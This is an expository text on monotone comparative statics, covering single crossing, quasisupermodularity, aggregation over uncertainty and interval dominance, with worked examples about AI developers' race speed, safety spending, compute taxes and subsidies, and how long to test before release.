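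A payoff can have increasing differences and still fail this test. Suppose that, leaving danger aside, going slow is worth 1 and going fast is worth 3. If the developer acquires a stake worth 3 that only a disaster can take away, as in Gan's model, the payoffs become 4 and 6. The gain from speed is 2 in both cases, so increasing differences holds, but the ratio of the fast payoff to the slow one drops from 3 to 1.5. Now suppose going slow is safe and going fast avoids disaster only half the time. The expected payoffs from going slow and fast are then 1 and 1.5 without the stake, and 4 and 3 with it, so the developer goes fast without the stake and slow with it.

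### Changing what the outcomes are worth

An expected payoff contains a second set of numbers that a modeller might want to rescale, the values of the outcomes. Let a safe win for the developer be worth 1, a safe win for the rival v, and a disaster 0. The two strategies have these odds:

| | Safe win | Rival's safe win | Disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.2v |
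| Slow | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.6v |

At v = 0.2, fast has a higher payoff than slow, 0.54 compared with 0.42. At v = 0.8, slow has the higher payoff, 0.78 compared with 0.66. The developer ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so that order doesn't determine its choice. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the enmity between the teams sets v.

The switch comes at v = 0.5. As the table shows, going fast instead of slow lowers the chance of the rival's safe win by 0.4 and raises the chances of the developer's own win and of disaster by 0.2 each. The developer is therefore swapping the rival's win for an even gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and that gamble is worth 0.5.

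A function that preserves the ranking of two choices when applied to their expected payoffs can reverse it when applied to each outcome's value before the expectation is taken. At v = 0.36, fast is ahead by 0.572 to 0.516, and it stays ahead if the modeller takes the square root of both expected payoffs. Taking the square root of each outcome's value instead leaves 1 and 0 unchanged but raises 0.36 to 0.6, which puts slow ahead by 0.66 to 0.62. The only changes to outcome values that preserve the ranking of every pair of gambles are multiplying all the values by the same positive number and adding the same constant to them all.

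When outcomes are sums of money, the direction also depends on the developer's attitude to risk. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its system will be hard or easy to control. Going slow earns 3 if it is hard and 5 if it is easy, while going fast earns 1 if it is hard and 8 if it is easy. Now suppose a government takes 1 from the developer, whatever its speed, if the system is hard to control. Earnings in that case fall to 2 for slow and 0 for fast. The gap is still 2, but a gap of 2 matters more to a risk-averse developer when it is poorer, so slow becomes more attractive. If the government instead takes 1 when the system is easy to control, the gap of 3 in that case is between 4 and 7 rather than 5 and 8, so fast becomes more attractive. Neither levy changes which speed earns more in either case, and neither affects the choice of a developer that cares only about average earnings.

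*Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025) identifies which changes of this sort push every risk-averse decision maker towards the safer of two actions, whatever it believes about the state of the world. The change must meet three conditions. First, it must not raise the riskier action's payoff in the bad states, where that action already pays less than the safer one. Second, it must not lower the safer action's payoff in the good states, where the safer action pays less. Third, roughly, at the odds that used to leave a risk-neutral decision maker indifferent, the safer action's expected payoff must still be at least as high as the riskier action's. The levy in the hard case meets all three conditions, but the levy in the easy case violates the second because it lowers the payoff from going slow in the good state.

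### Averaging over unknown rivals

A developer often has to choose before it knows what kind of rival it faces. Suppose the rival is either reckless or cautious, and let t be the price of compute. The gain from going fast instead of slow is:

| | Low t | High t |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless rival | +3 | +1 |
| Cautious rival | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | +1 | −1 |

The developer goes fast at both prices against a reckless rival and slow at both against a cautious one. The gain from going fast satisfies single crossing in each case, since it never goes from positive to negative. But if the two rivals are equally likely, the expected gain is half the sum of the two gains, which is positive at the low price and negative at the high one. The developer therefore switches from fast to slow as the price rises, even though the price would not change its choice if it knew which rival it faced.

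Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, found the exact condition that rules this out. Let f and g be two gains that each satisfy single crossing. They have signed-ratio monotonicity if, whenever f is positive and g is negative at some t,

−g(t)/f(t) ≥ −g(t′)/f(t′) for every t′ > t

and the same holds with f and g exchanged. In words, when the two gains disagree about the better choice, the loss must not grow relative to the gain as the parameter rises. Here the ratio goes from 2/3 to 2, so the condition fails.

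The ratio also shows which beliefs reverse the developer's choice as t rises. If the reckless rival has weight α and the cautious one has weight 1, the weighted sum αf + g is positive exactly when α exceeds −g/f, which is 2/3 at the low price and 2 at the high one. Any α between these two numbers makes the developer slow down as t rises. This range corresponds to a probability of between 40 and about 67 per cent that the rival is reckless. Outside it, the developer keeps to one speed. If the loss against the cautious rival had shrunk from 2 to 2/3 or less, the ratio would not have risen, and no belief would have produced a reversal.

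With more than two possible rivals, checking the gains in pairs is enough. Quah and Strulovici prove this by matching losses with gains. Suppose the gains against three rivals at the low t are +1, −2 and +3. Half of the loss cancels the +1, and the other half cancels a third of the +3, which leaves a surplus of 2. Each matched pair sums to zero, so by the result for two gains its sum cannot be negative at a higher t, and neither can the surplus. The pairwise condition is also necessary if the modeller wants the direction to hold for every possible belief about the rivals.

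Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, point out that the 2012 theorem as printed omits the requirement that each gain itself satisfy single crossing. Without it, a developer facing a single possible rival and a gain that goes from +1 to −1 would meet the theorem's conditions, because there is no second gain to form a ratio with.

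Averaging preserves increasing differences, because if gains never shrink, neither does their average. But a developer's attitude to risk can remove this guarantee. Suppose cheaper compute increases the extra profit from a larger training run at every level of demand for the finished model. A developer that maximises expected profit then never chooses a smaller run when compute gets cheaper. But a developer that maximises the expected utility of profit also becomes richer as compute gets cheaper, so each extra dollar may matter less to it. Where demand is strong, its utility gain from the larger run can therefore shrink even as the dollar gain grows.

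Quah and Strulovici solve a version of this problem for a monopolist that sets its output before it knows demand. Ties aside, a fall in marginal cost never reduces its output if three conditions hold. First, total cost must rise with output and must not increase when marginal cost falls. Second, stronger demand must raise the price and reduce the percentage by which the price drops as output grows. Third, the firm must not become more averse to gambles of a fixed size as it gets richer. The firm need not be risk-averse, and its profit can have several peaks.

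### When the parameter changes the odds

So far t has changed the gain against each rival and left the developer's beliefs alone. News about a rival does the opposite. Suppose going fast instead of slow loses 4 against a slow rival, gains 6 against a medium one, and gains only 1 against a fast one, which is hard to beat at any speed. The developer starts with the first of these forecasts and then receives one of the other two:

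| | Slow rival | Medium rival | Fast rival | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Second forecast | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third forecast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Under both new forecasts the rival is faster than under the first, meaning that the chance of facing a rival at or above any given speed is at least as high. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Yet the developer slows down after the second forecast.

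Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, studies which assumptions about the odds are needed for a given assumption about the payoff, and the reverse. If the gain from speed never falls as the rival gets faster, stochastic dominance is enough, because shifting probability towards faster rivals cannot lower the average gain. If the gain only crosses zero once, as it does here, the odds must satisfy a stronger condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property. This requires that the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each type of rival never falls as the rival gets faster. The third forecast meets this condition, with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3, but the second does not, because its ratios fall from 1 to 0.2 before rising to 5.

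Sarver's proof uses the point where the gain changes sign, which here is the medium rival. Under the likelihood ratio property, the ratio of new to old probability is no higher for any rival that makes speed a mistake than for the medium rival, and no lower for any faster rival. The new expected gain is therefore at least the old one multiplied by the medium rival's ratio. For the third forecast that ratio is 1, so the expected gain had to be at least 1.5.

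*Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2010), an earlier version of their 2012 paper, derives the same result from signed ratios. Here the ratio is the slow rival's loss divided by the medium rival's gain, each multiplied by its probability. Under the first forecast the weighted loss is 1.6 and the weighted gain is 3, so the ratio is about 0.53. The third forecast lowers this ratio to about 0.27, while the second raises it to about 2.67.

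Many standard distributions have the likelihood ratio property, including normal distributions with the same spread and different means, and exponential distributions with different means. But the result covers only one unknown quantity. If the developer is unsure both how fast its rival is and how hard its own system will be to control, the expected gain can satisfy single crossing at each level of difficulty but violate it once the modeller averages over the levels, as in the earlier example of the reckless and the cautious rival.

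Athey's other main result does extend to several unknowns. If the payoff and the probabilities are both log-supermodular, the expected payoff is too. This result places stricter conditions on the payoff, which cannot be negative, so it excludes most models in which a disaster harms the developer more than the prize benefits it. But the direction also stays the same under any factor that depends only on the developer's choice, such as an unknown chance that its own haste causes a disaster.

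### The link with risk attitude

Curello and colleagues show that signed-ratio monotonicity is closely related to the older idea of comparing two people's risk aversion. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble, so does the second. The outcomes need not be sums of money, so the definition also applies to an AI race, where they involve a developer, its rival and a disaster.

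Their result concerns a payoff U(y, t) from outcome y at parameter value t. A higher t makes the developer at least as risk-averse exactly when two conditions hold. First, for any two outcomes, the difference between their payoffs satisfies single crossing whichever is subtracted from the other, which means that the developer ranks the two outcomes in the same order at every t. Second, for each outcome y, the differences between its payoff and those of the other outcomes satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. The reason is that comparing a certain outcome with a gamble means averaging these differences, weighted by the gamble's probabilities. A preference for the certain outcome persists as t rises for every gamble only if every such average satisfies single crossing.

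In the earlier race with values 1, v and 0, let v be the parameter and take the rival's safe win as the certain outcome. It is better than a disaster by v and worse than the developer's own win by 1 − v. The ratio (1 − v)/v falls from 4 at v = 0.2 to ¼ at v = 0.8, so the condition holds. A developer with v = 0.2 prefers a gamble between its own win and a disaster to the rival's win if the gamble offers more than a 20 per cent chance of winning, while one with v = 0.8 needs more than 80 per cent. Greater hostility to the rival therefore has the same effect on these choices as a greater appetite for risk. Going fast amounts to swapping the rival's win for an even gamble, so only the more hostile developer goes fast.

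Choi and Smith (2017) had already used risk aversion in a related problem, determining when a weighted sum of single-peaked functions has a single peak. Suppose a developer's payoffs from slow, medium and fast are 4, 1 and 0 against one rival and 0, 1 and 4 against another. Each set has one peak, but the totals are 4, 2 and 4, with a peak at either end. Choi and Smith show that the sum keeps a single peak if the rising part of each function is more risk-averse (more sharply curved) than the falling part of any of them. Without such a condition, a modeller who averages over unknown rivals and then uses the first-order condition might mistake the dip in the middle for the best choice.

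## Choosing speed and safety together: quasisupermodularity

A developer that controls its safety spending as well as its speed may respond to a bonus for speed by cutting safety, even if the bonus has nothing to do with safety. Suppose it picks a low or a high level of each, with these payoffs:

| | Low safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 0 | 1 |
| High speed | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The best plan is slow and safe. Suppose high speed becomes worth 0.6 more at either level of safety, perhaps because customers pay extra for an early release. The payoffs in the bottom row rise to 1.4 and 1.1, and the best plan becomes fast and unsafe. The bonus satisfies increasing differences, because it doesn't reduce the gain from any increase in speed or safety, yet the best plan now has more speed and less safety.

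The original table already had this problem. Raising speed increases the payoff by 0.8 at low safety but reduces it by 0.5 at high safety, a pattern that quasisupermodularity rules out.

### Joins, meets and the definition

Write a plan as a pair, speed first and safety second. The join of two plans a and b, written a ∨ b, takes the higher speed and the higher safety of the two. The meet, a ∧ b, takes the lower of each. If a is fast and unsafe and b is slow and safe, their join is fast and safe and their meet is slow and unsafe. A payoff is quasisupermodular if, for every two plans a and b:

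- if u(a) ≥ u(a ∧ b), then u(a ∨ b) ≥ u(b);
- if u(a) > u(a ∧ b), then u(a ∨ b) > u(b).

Moving from a ∧ b to a raises only the choices that are higher in a than in b. Moving from b to a ∨ b raises the same choices by the same amounts, but with the other choices at a higher level. In the table, the first move raises the payoff by 0.8 and the second lowers it by 0.5, so quasisupermodularity fails.

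With two choices, quasisupermodularity amounts to single crossing in both directions. Speed must have the single-crossing property with safety as the parameter, and safety must have it with speed as the parameter. One direction is not enough. Suppose the payoffs are 0 for doing neither, −1 for high speed alone, 2 for high safety alone and −2 for both. Extra speed lowers the payoff at either level of safety, so speed has the property. But extra safety raises the payoff by 2 at low speed and lowers it by 1 at high speed, so safety does not have it.

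For smooth payoffs, supermodularity is usually easier to check than quasisupermodularity, which it implies. It requires every cross-derivative between two choices to be at least zero. A payoff is also quasisupermodular if some strictly increasing transformation of it, such as its logarithm, is supermodular.

### The full theorem

The strong set order extends to plans. A set B is at least as high as a set A if, for every a in A and b in B, the meet a ∧ b belongs to A and the join a ∨ b belongs to B. Shannon and Milgrom proved that the set of best plans rises with both the parameter and the set of available plans if and only if two conditions hold:

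- the payoff is quasisupermodular in the choices at every parameter value;
- it has the single-crossing property for every pair of plans in which one is at least as high as the other in every choice.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient is similar to the one for a single choice. Let a be best among the plans in S at t, and let b be best among the plans in a higher set S′ at a higher value t′.

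1. The meet a ∧ b is in S, so a is at least as good as a ∧ b at t. By quasisupermodularity, a ∨ b is at least as good as b at t, and by single crossing it still is at t′. Since a ∨ b is in S′, it is also best there.
2. If a ∧ b were not best at t, a would be strictly better than it. The strict halves of the two conditions would then make a ∨ b strictly better than b at t′, which is impossible.

If each set has only one best plan, neither speed nor safety falls.

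A modeller has to check single crossing for speed and safety jointly. Suppose that raising only speed or only safety lowers a developer's payoff by 1, while raising both increases it by 1. Against a faster rival, raising both instead lowers the payoff by 0.5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Each choice still satisfies single crossing on its own, because against either rival extra speed lowers the payoff at low safety and raises it at high safety, and extra safety has the same effects at low and high speed. The payoff is also quasisupermodular against either rival. Yet the best plan falls from high levels of both to low levels of both. Increasing differences would rule this out, because a joint increase is one single increase followed by another, and if a faster rival reduces neither gain, it can't reduce their sum.

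Because the theorem also covers changes in the available plans, it applies to some regulations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum level of safety investment for a generalist, which moves first, and for the specialists that invest after it. Raising that minimum moves the set of permitted plans up in the strong set order, so it never slows down a developer whose payoff is quasisupermodular, if we ignore ties and hold the other players' choices fixed. By the same reasoning, a stricter cap on speed never makes such a developer spend more on safety.

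A safety floor can slow down a developer whose payoff is not quasisupermodular. With a bonus of 0.4 for speed in the opening table, the payoff from high speed is 1.2 at low safety and 0.9 at high safety, so the developer chooses high speed and low safety. If a regulator requires high safety, the payoff is 1 from going slow and only 0.9 from going fast, so the developer slows down.

### Direct effects and feedback

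In Amir and Rietzke's terms, single crossing makes a parameter's direct effect on each choice positive, and quasisupermodularity makes its indirect effect through the other choices reinforce the direct one.

An example of Sarver's shows the two effects in conflict. Reading x as speed and y as safety spending, the payoff is

u = 3t·x + (2 + t)·y − (x + y)² − x² − y²

A higher t raises the return to both choices, but the term (x + y)² means that more of either lowers the return to the other. When t is between 2/5 and 4, the best plan is x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6. Safety spending, y, therefore falls as t rises, even though the direct effect of t on it is positive.

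Sarver suggests imagining two managers, each of whom controls one choice and responds to the other's last decision. At t = 1 both choices are ½. If t rises to 2, the managers first choose a speed of 1.25 and safety spending of 0.75. Each then finds that the other's increase has raised costs, and they cut back to 1.125 and 0.375. In the next round they choose 1.31 and 0.44, and their choices eventually settle at 4/3 and 1/3. A modeller who knew only the direct effects could not have predicted these final choices.

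When two choices are substitutes, reversing the order of one sometimes helps. In the opening table, the second choice can be cuts in safety instead of safety. Raising speed then lowers the payoff by 0.5 without cuts and raises it by 0.8 with them. Making cuts lowers the payoff by 1 at low speed and raises it by 0.3 at high speed. The payoff is now quasisupermodular, so the theorem implies that a bonus for speed never reduces speed or increases safety. The reversal doesn't help in Sarver's example, because a higher t directly encourages speed and discourages cuts in safety. It also doesn't help with three choices that are all substitutes for one another, since reversing any number of them leaves at least one pair of substitutes.

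Feedback also matters for timing. A laboratory can often redirect chips within days but needs months to build a safety team. Sarver presents the Le Chatelier principle of Milgrom and Roberts (1996): under the theorem's conditions, a choice that can adjust at once moves at least as far in the long run, after the other choice has adjusted, as in the short run. Without such conditions, it may overshoot. In one of their examples, adapted here with specific prices, a firm makes a product worth 2 with either two workers, or one worker and a machine that rents for 0.5. When the wage rises from 0.4 to 1.2, two workers cost more than the product is worth, so the firm drops from two workers to none until it can rent a machine, then hires one.

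### A fixed compute budget

So far the developer could combine any speed with any level of safety. Now suppose it has 10 units of compute to divide between the two. The plans (8, 2) and (2, 8) are available, and so is their meet, (2, 2), but their join, (8, 8), would take 16 units. The theorem requires the available plans to form a lattice, which is a set that contains the join and the meet of any two of its members. A budget set is not a lattice because it can leave out the join, as it does here.

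The failure affects the conclusion as well as the proof. Suppose a training run needs 3 units of compute and is worth 5, while each unit spent on safety is worth 1. The payoff is supermodular because it is the sum of a term that depends only on training and a term that depends only on safety. With 2 units, the developer can't do the training run, so it spends both on safety. With 3, it does the training run, because spending all 3 on safety would be worth only 3, and the larger budget therefore reduces its safety spending from 2 to zero.

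If the developer always uses its whole budget K, it makes only one choice, because putting x units into speed leaves K − x for safety. The payoff becomes v(x, t) = u(x, K − x, t). For a smooth payoff, v has increasing differences if a higher t raises the return to speed by at least as much as the return to safety. Ties aside, speed then never falls and safety never rises as t increases. The single-choice methods apply, so the modeller doesn't need to know whether speed and safety are complements. Gan's model also reduces to one choice, the research share, because the safety share is fixed and the compute that serves customers doesn't enter the payoff.

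The same substitution shows what happens when the budget itself grows. With x for speed and y for safety, the cross-derivative of v between x and K is

u_xy − u_yy

This is positive if speed and safety are complements and the returns to safety diminish. More compute then never reduces speed. The corresponding expression for safety is u_xy − u_xx, so safety never falls if the returns to speed diminish. The training run does not meet this second requirement because it is worth nothing until the third unit.

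**Using a different set order.** Quah, in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, pointed out that in some problems no ordering of the choices both fits the question and ranks the constraint sets in the strong set order. Combining supermodularity with concavity avoids this problem. Barthel and Sabarwal extend the approach to payoffs with parameters and to cases where one or two of the choices come in whole units. They replace the strong set order with the weaker directional set order, which moves plans only part of the way to their join and meet.

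For example, (8, 2) uses a budget of 10 and (2, 9) uses a budget of 11. Their join costs 17, which is more than either budget. But moving one unit of safety compute from the second plan to the first gives (8, 3), which fits the larger budget, and (2, 8), which fits the smaller one, as the directional order requires. If the payoff is supermodular and concave, then for every best plan under the smaller budget, some best plan under the larger one has at least as much of both choices, provided that a best plan exists.

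With three or more choices in whole units, budget sets may not be comparable even in this weaker order. Barthel and Sabarwal give the example of (1, 0, 0) from a budget of 1 and (0, 1, 1) from a budget of 2, with all prices equal to 1. Moving both units from the second plan to the first gives (1, 1, 1), which costs 3 and exceeds the larger budget. Moving neither leaves the second plan at a cost of 2, which exceeds the smaller budget. Anything in between splits a unit.

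Their method is less useful when the budget stays fixed and the payoff changes. For speed and safety both to rise, the change in payoff must not alter the ranking of any two plans that trade one against the other. This restriction is severe but natural, since a developer that has spent its whole budget cannot increase both.

*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2026) relaxes the lattice requirement in another way. For any two plans, the available set must contain a plan above both, with no smaller plan also above both, and a plan below both, with no larger plan also below both. There can be more than one of each, so two plans need not have a single join. This condition covers a developer choosing from the packages (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), where both (2, 1) and (1, 2) can serve as the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1). It doesn't cover a budget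 of 10, because no plan within the budget lies above both (8, 2) and (2, 8).

### Performance and safety with compute at a price

A developer that can buy as much compute as it likes at a given price has no budget set to worry about. Each developer in the model of Jensen and colleagues buys Xp units of compute for performance and Xs for safety at a price r per unit. Performance p and safety s follow power laws:

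p = B·Xp^β and s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

The constants A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, and a positive θ means that better performance makes safety harder. The developer avoids causing a disaster with probability σi = s/(1 + s), so s is the odds of being safe. In the base case the risks are independent, and the chance σ that nobody causes a disaster is the product of all the developers' σi. The chance of winning, q, is the developer's share of total performance. With a prize of 1 and a disaster loss of d, the payoff is

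u = σ(q + d) − d − r(Xs + Xp)

We hold the rivals' purchases fixed. The compute bill is a sum of separate terms for Xs and Xp, so whether the two purchases are complements depends only on σ(q + d). The condition follows in three steps.

1. One per cent more safety compute raises σi by about α·σi(1 − σi) percentage points. The gain, before the bill, is therefore proportional to σi(1 − σi)(q + d).
2. One per cent more performance compute raises q by about β·q(1 − q) percentage points. It also lowers σi by about θβ·σi(1 − σi) points, because it makes safety harder.
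3. Together, these two changes raise the gain in step 1, or leave it the same, exactly when q(1 − q) ≥ (1 − 2σi)·θ·(q + d).

The left side arises because a developer with a better chance of winning has more to lose from a disaster. The right side reflects how much performance reduces safety. A given percentage change in s moves σi most when σi is ½. When σi is above ½, a fall in s therefore makes safety compute more effective, and the condition always holds for positive θ. The condition may fail when σi is below ½, because a fall in s then makes safety compute less effective.

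With θ = 1 and q = ½, the purchases are complements when σi is at least ¼ for d = 0, and at least 5/12 for d = 1. The loss d affects the threshold because the risks are independent. Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The same steps then give the condition 1 − q ≥ (1 − 2σi)·θ, which doesn't depend on d.

The threshold exists only because compute costs money or disasters cause losses. If r and d were both zero, the payoff would be σq, whose logarithm is supermodular at every level of safety when θ is not negative, so the payoff would be quasisupermodular everywhere. Subtracting the cost of compute can destroy that property, which is why the condition above is cardinal.

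The theorem applies if the condition holds for every combination of purchases within some range and the best plans at two compute prices lie in that range. A higher compute price r makes every increase in either purchase less attractive, so, ties aside, each purchase falls or stays the same.

For θ ≥ 0, the condition holds at any best plan that includes some performance compute. The last unit of performance compute has to earn its price, which requires

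q(1 − q) > (1 − σi)·θ·(q + d)

The right side of this inequality is at least as large as that of the complementarity condition, because 1 − σi is at least 1 − 2σi. With θ = 1 and q = ½, a best plan must have σi above ½ if d = 0 and above 5/6 if d = 1. These thresholds are twice those for complementarity. At a smooth peak, a small price rise therefore reduces both purchases.

A larger price rise might make the developer jump to a distant plan, and the condition must then also hold between the old plan and the new one. When d = 0, it always does. Suppose one purchase rose with the price while the other fell. Then one of the two best plans has both the least safety compute and the most performance compute in the range, and so the lowest σi and the highest q. The condition holds at that plan because the plan is optimal. With d = 0 the condition is 1 − q ≥ (1 − 2σi)·θ, which is hardest to satisfy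 when σi is lowest and q is highest, so it holds in the rest of the range too. The purchases are therefore complements throughout the range, and one cannot rise while the other falls. When d is positive, a low chance of winning can break the condition somewhere in the range, so the modeller has to check it.

### When buying less compute makes a developer safer

When both purchases fall, safety can rise or fall, because less safety compute lowers s and less performance raises it. If both shrink by the same proportion, s falls when α > θβ and rises when α < θβ. With α = β = 0.5, halving both multiplies s by 1.19 when θ = 1.5 and by 0.84 when θ = 0.5. A developer that started with an 80 per cent chance of causing no disaster would then have a chance of about 83 per cent in the first case and 77 per cent in the second.

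However, the developer need not cut both purchases in the same proportion. If θ = 1.5 and the developer halves its performance compute but cuts its safety compute by three quarters, s is multiplied by 0.84, so safety falls. Rivals also face the higher price and change their own purchases.

The first claim of Jensen and colleagues, that a higher price makes identical developers safer if and only if θ > α/β, accounts for all of this. The condition is the same as for a proportional cut. They did not prove the claim. They solved the model for a finite set of parameter values and accepted each claim if it held at every one. To solve the model, their program starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each developer's purchases with its best response to the others', until nothing changes. They call the results "robust observations about the model's behavior" rather than strict mathematical results.

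For two identical developers with α no greater than ½ and θ not negative, which includes their illustration with α = β = 0.5, the first-order conditions are enough to prove the claim for any smooth equilibrium in which both choose the same purchases. Let m be each developer's chance of causing no disaster, and let D = ½ + d. At such an equilibrium q = ½, and the conditions are

r·Xs = α·m²(1 − m)·D

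r·Xp = β·m²·[¼ − θ(1 − m)·D]

Substituting these purchases into the formula for s, which equals m/(1 − m), and taking logarithms gives

(1 − 2α + 2θβ)·log m − (1 + α)·log(1 − m) + θβ·log[¼ − θ(1 − m)·D] = (θβ − α)·log r + constant

As m rises, the middle term on the left strictly rises and the others do not fall. A higher price therefore raises m exactly when θβ > α, that is, when θ > α/β.

The simple rule no longer holds when only one developer's price changes. Jensen and colleagues find that, as long as d is positive, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes disaster more likely. In that case, the chance of a safe outcome first falls and then rises as the price drops, so it doesn't move in a single direction over the whole range of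 prices.

A subsidy's effect on safety also depends on who receives it. Suppose the risks are independent and one developer has a higher B, so it gets more performance from the same compute. At low θ, subsidizing this developer is worse for safety than subsidizing its competitor, because a wider performance gap pushes the weaker developer to cut corners on safety. If θ is high enough, subsidizing the stronger developer is better, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on the stronger one. In the plotted example, though, giving no subsidy is safest when θ is high.

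### Comparing a compute levy with a compute subsidy

Tax policy may soon shift from favouring AI to penalising it. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that preferential tax policies partly fund the AI boom in the United States, and lists possible taxes on data centres, cloud computing and chips. Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants to impose a new excise tax on data centres and stop them from using certain existing tax breaks.

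A flat levy per unit of compute is easy to analyse because it only changes r. But a levy might apply only above a threshold, and then one purchase can push the other into the taxed range. In this example, the levy takes 2.5 from a developer that buys large amounts of both kinds of compute, and the subsidy pays 1 to any developer that buys a large amount of at least one:

| | Neither | Performance only | Safety only | Both |
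|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| No policy | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Subsidy | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |

Under the levy, extra performance compute raises the payoff by 1 if the developer buys little safety compute, but lowers it by 0.7 if the developer buys a lot. The payoff is therefore not quasisupermodular, so the standard theorem doesn't apply.

The earlier comparison of an emissions tax with a research subsidy is one case of a general result by Amir and Rietzke, which requires quasisupermodularity only of a payoff lying between those under the two policies. Any increase in the plan that raises the payoff under the tax must also raise this middle payoff, and any increase that raises the middle payoff must also raise the payoff under the subsidy. The payoff with no policy qualifies here because neither the tax nor the subsidy falls as purchases rise.

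To see why one such payoff is enough, let a be best under the levy and b be best under the subsidy. Then a is at least as good as a ∧ b under the levy, and therefore with no policy. By quasisupermodularity, a ∨ b is at least as good as b with no policy, and therefore under the subsidy. The proof uses quasisupermodularity only for the no-policy payoff. Ties aside, the developer buys at least as much of both kinds of compute under the subsidy as under the levy, whatever thresholds, caps or exemptions the two policies contain. In the table, it buys both kinds under the subsidy and only safety compute under the levy.

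The middle payoff can also be one of the two payoffs being compared. If the payoff is supermodular under a flat levy, a modeller can compare that levy with any levy that adds a surcharge to it, however irregular the surcharge.

Without a suitable middle payoff, the comparison can fail. Suppose the levy is already in force and safety compute then becomes 0.5 more expensive. The payoffs from "safety only" and "both" fall to 0.7 and 0, so the developer switches to performance compute alone. It now buys more performance compute even though no cost has fallen.

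## Deciding when to stop testing and release: interval dominance

A developer with a finished system must decide how long to test it before release. Suppose the first month of testing is worth a net 10 because it finds serious faults that are cheap to fix. Months two and three each lose a net 6 while engineers build harder tests. Those tests yield a net 6 per month in months four to six. If a rival releases a similar system first, testing ends and the developer earns nothing more.

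Let λ be the rival's hazard rate, the chance per month that it releases now if it has not done so already. The rival is still absent at month s with probability e^(−λs). If u(s) is the net benefit of testing at that moment, a plan to stop at month x is worth

V(x) = ∫₀ˣ e^(−λs)·u(s) ds

| Planned length of testing | None | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rival (λ = 0.5) | 0 | 7.87 | 3.27 | 5.35 |
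| Slow rival (λ = 0.05) | 0 | 9.75 | −1.11 | 13.28 |

The best plan is to test for one month against the fast rival and six against the slow one, with the switch at a hazard of about 0.16. The calculus method misses this change because the value peaks at one month and at six whatever the hazard, and the developer jumps from one peak to the other.

If the parameter is the rival's slowness, so that a higher value means a lower λ, single crossing fails. Three months of testing is better than no testing against the fast rival but worse against the slow one, because the slow rival is less likely to cut short the second and third months, which lower the developer's payoff. This comparison doesn't affect the choice, since one month of testing is better than either.

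In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) use a cash flow with the same three phases to explain why stopping problems need their own condition. In the abstract of their earlier article on interval dominance, they describe single crossing as "typically violated" in such problems.

### The order and its theorem

The interval dominance order of Quah and Strulovici leaves out comparisons like the one between no testing and three months of testing. It applies both parts of single crossing to a pair of choices x′ > x only if, at the lower parameter value t, x′ is at least as good as every available choice from x to x′. For each such pair, x′ must still be at least as good as x at every t′ > t, and strictly better if it was strictly better at t.

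In the example, the interval dominance condition doesn't apply to the pair of zero and three months, because one month beats three against the fast rival. It does apply to two and six months, because against the fast rival six is worth 5.35, two is worth 5.01, and nothing in between is better than six. Six must therefore also beat two against the slow rival, and it does, by 13.28 to 4.19.

The theorem is that the best choices then rise, in the strong set order, on every unbroken range of choices. To prove it, suppose that a is best at t and a lower choice b is best at t′. Because the range is unbroken, it contains every choice between b and a, and at t none of them is better than a. The order therefore applies to this pair, and the rest of the proof is the same as for single crossing. The choice can fall from a to b only if the two tie at both t and t′.

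The converse also holds if every range between two choices contains a best choice. If a restricted pair x and x′ violates either half of the condition, the best choices fail to rise on the range from x to x′. Interval dominance is therefore the weakest condition that guarantees that the best choices rise on all unbroken ranges.

Many testing rules leave the range of allowed test lengths unbroken. A deadline removes only the longest tests, and a required minimum removes only the shortest. If a regulator requires at least two months in the example, the developer tests for six against either rival. The direction still holds, but against the fast rival the rule lengthens testing from one month to six, rather than to the required two.

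Fixed review dates leave gaps in the range of testing times a developer can choose. If a regulator accepts releases only at the start or after three months, the developer tests for three months against the fast rival and not at all against the slow one. In an earlier example, removing the fastest of three speeds reversed the direction of the developer's choice. The two remaining speeds still form an unbroken range, so the payoff in that example violates interval dominance as well as single crossing.

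### The derivative test

Let f be the payoff at the lower parameter value and g the payoff at the higher one. Quah and Strulovici prove that g dominates f in the interval order if

g′(x) ≥ α(x)·f′(x)

at almost every x, for some function α that is positive and never falls. The choices must form a continuous range, and both payoffs must equal the integrals of their slopes, which rules out jumps.

The proof uses the fact that x′ maximizes f on the range from x to x′. Integrating the inequality shows that g(x′) − g(x) is at least the integral of α·f′ over that range. We can picture α as starting at α(x) and rising in small steps.

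1. The starting level contributes α(x)·[f(x′) − f(x)] to the integral.
2. A step of size δ at some point z multiplies every later slope, so it adds δ·[f(x′) − f(z)]. This cannot be negative, because x′ is at least as good as z.

Together these give

g(x′) − g(x) ≥ α(x)·[f(x′) − f(x)]

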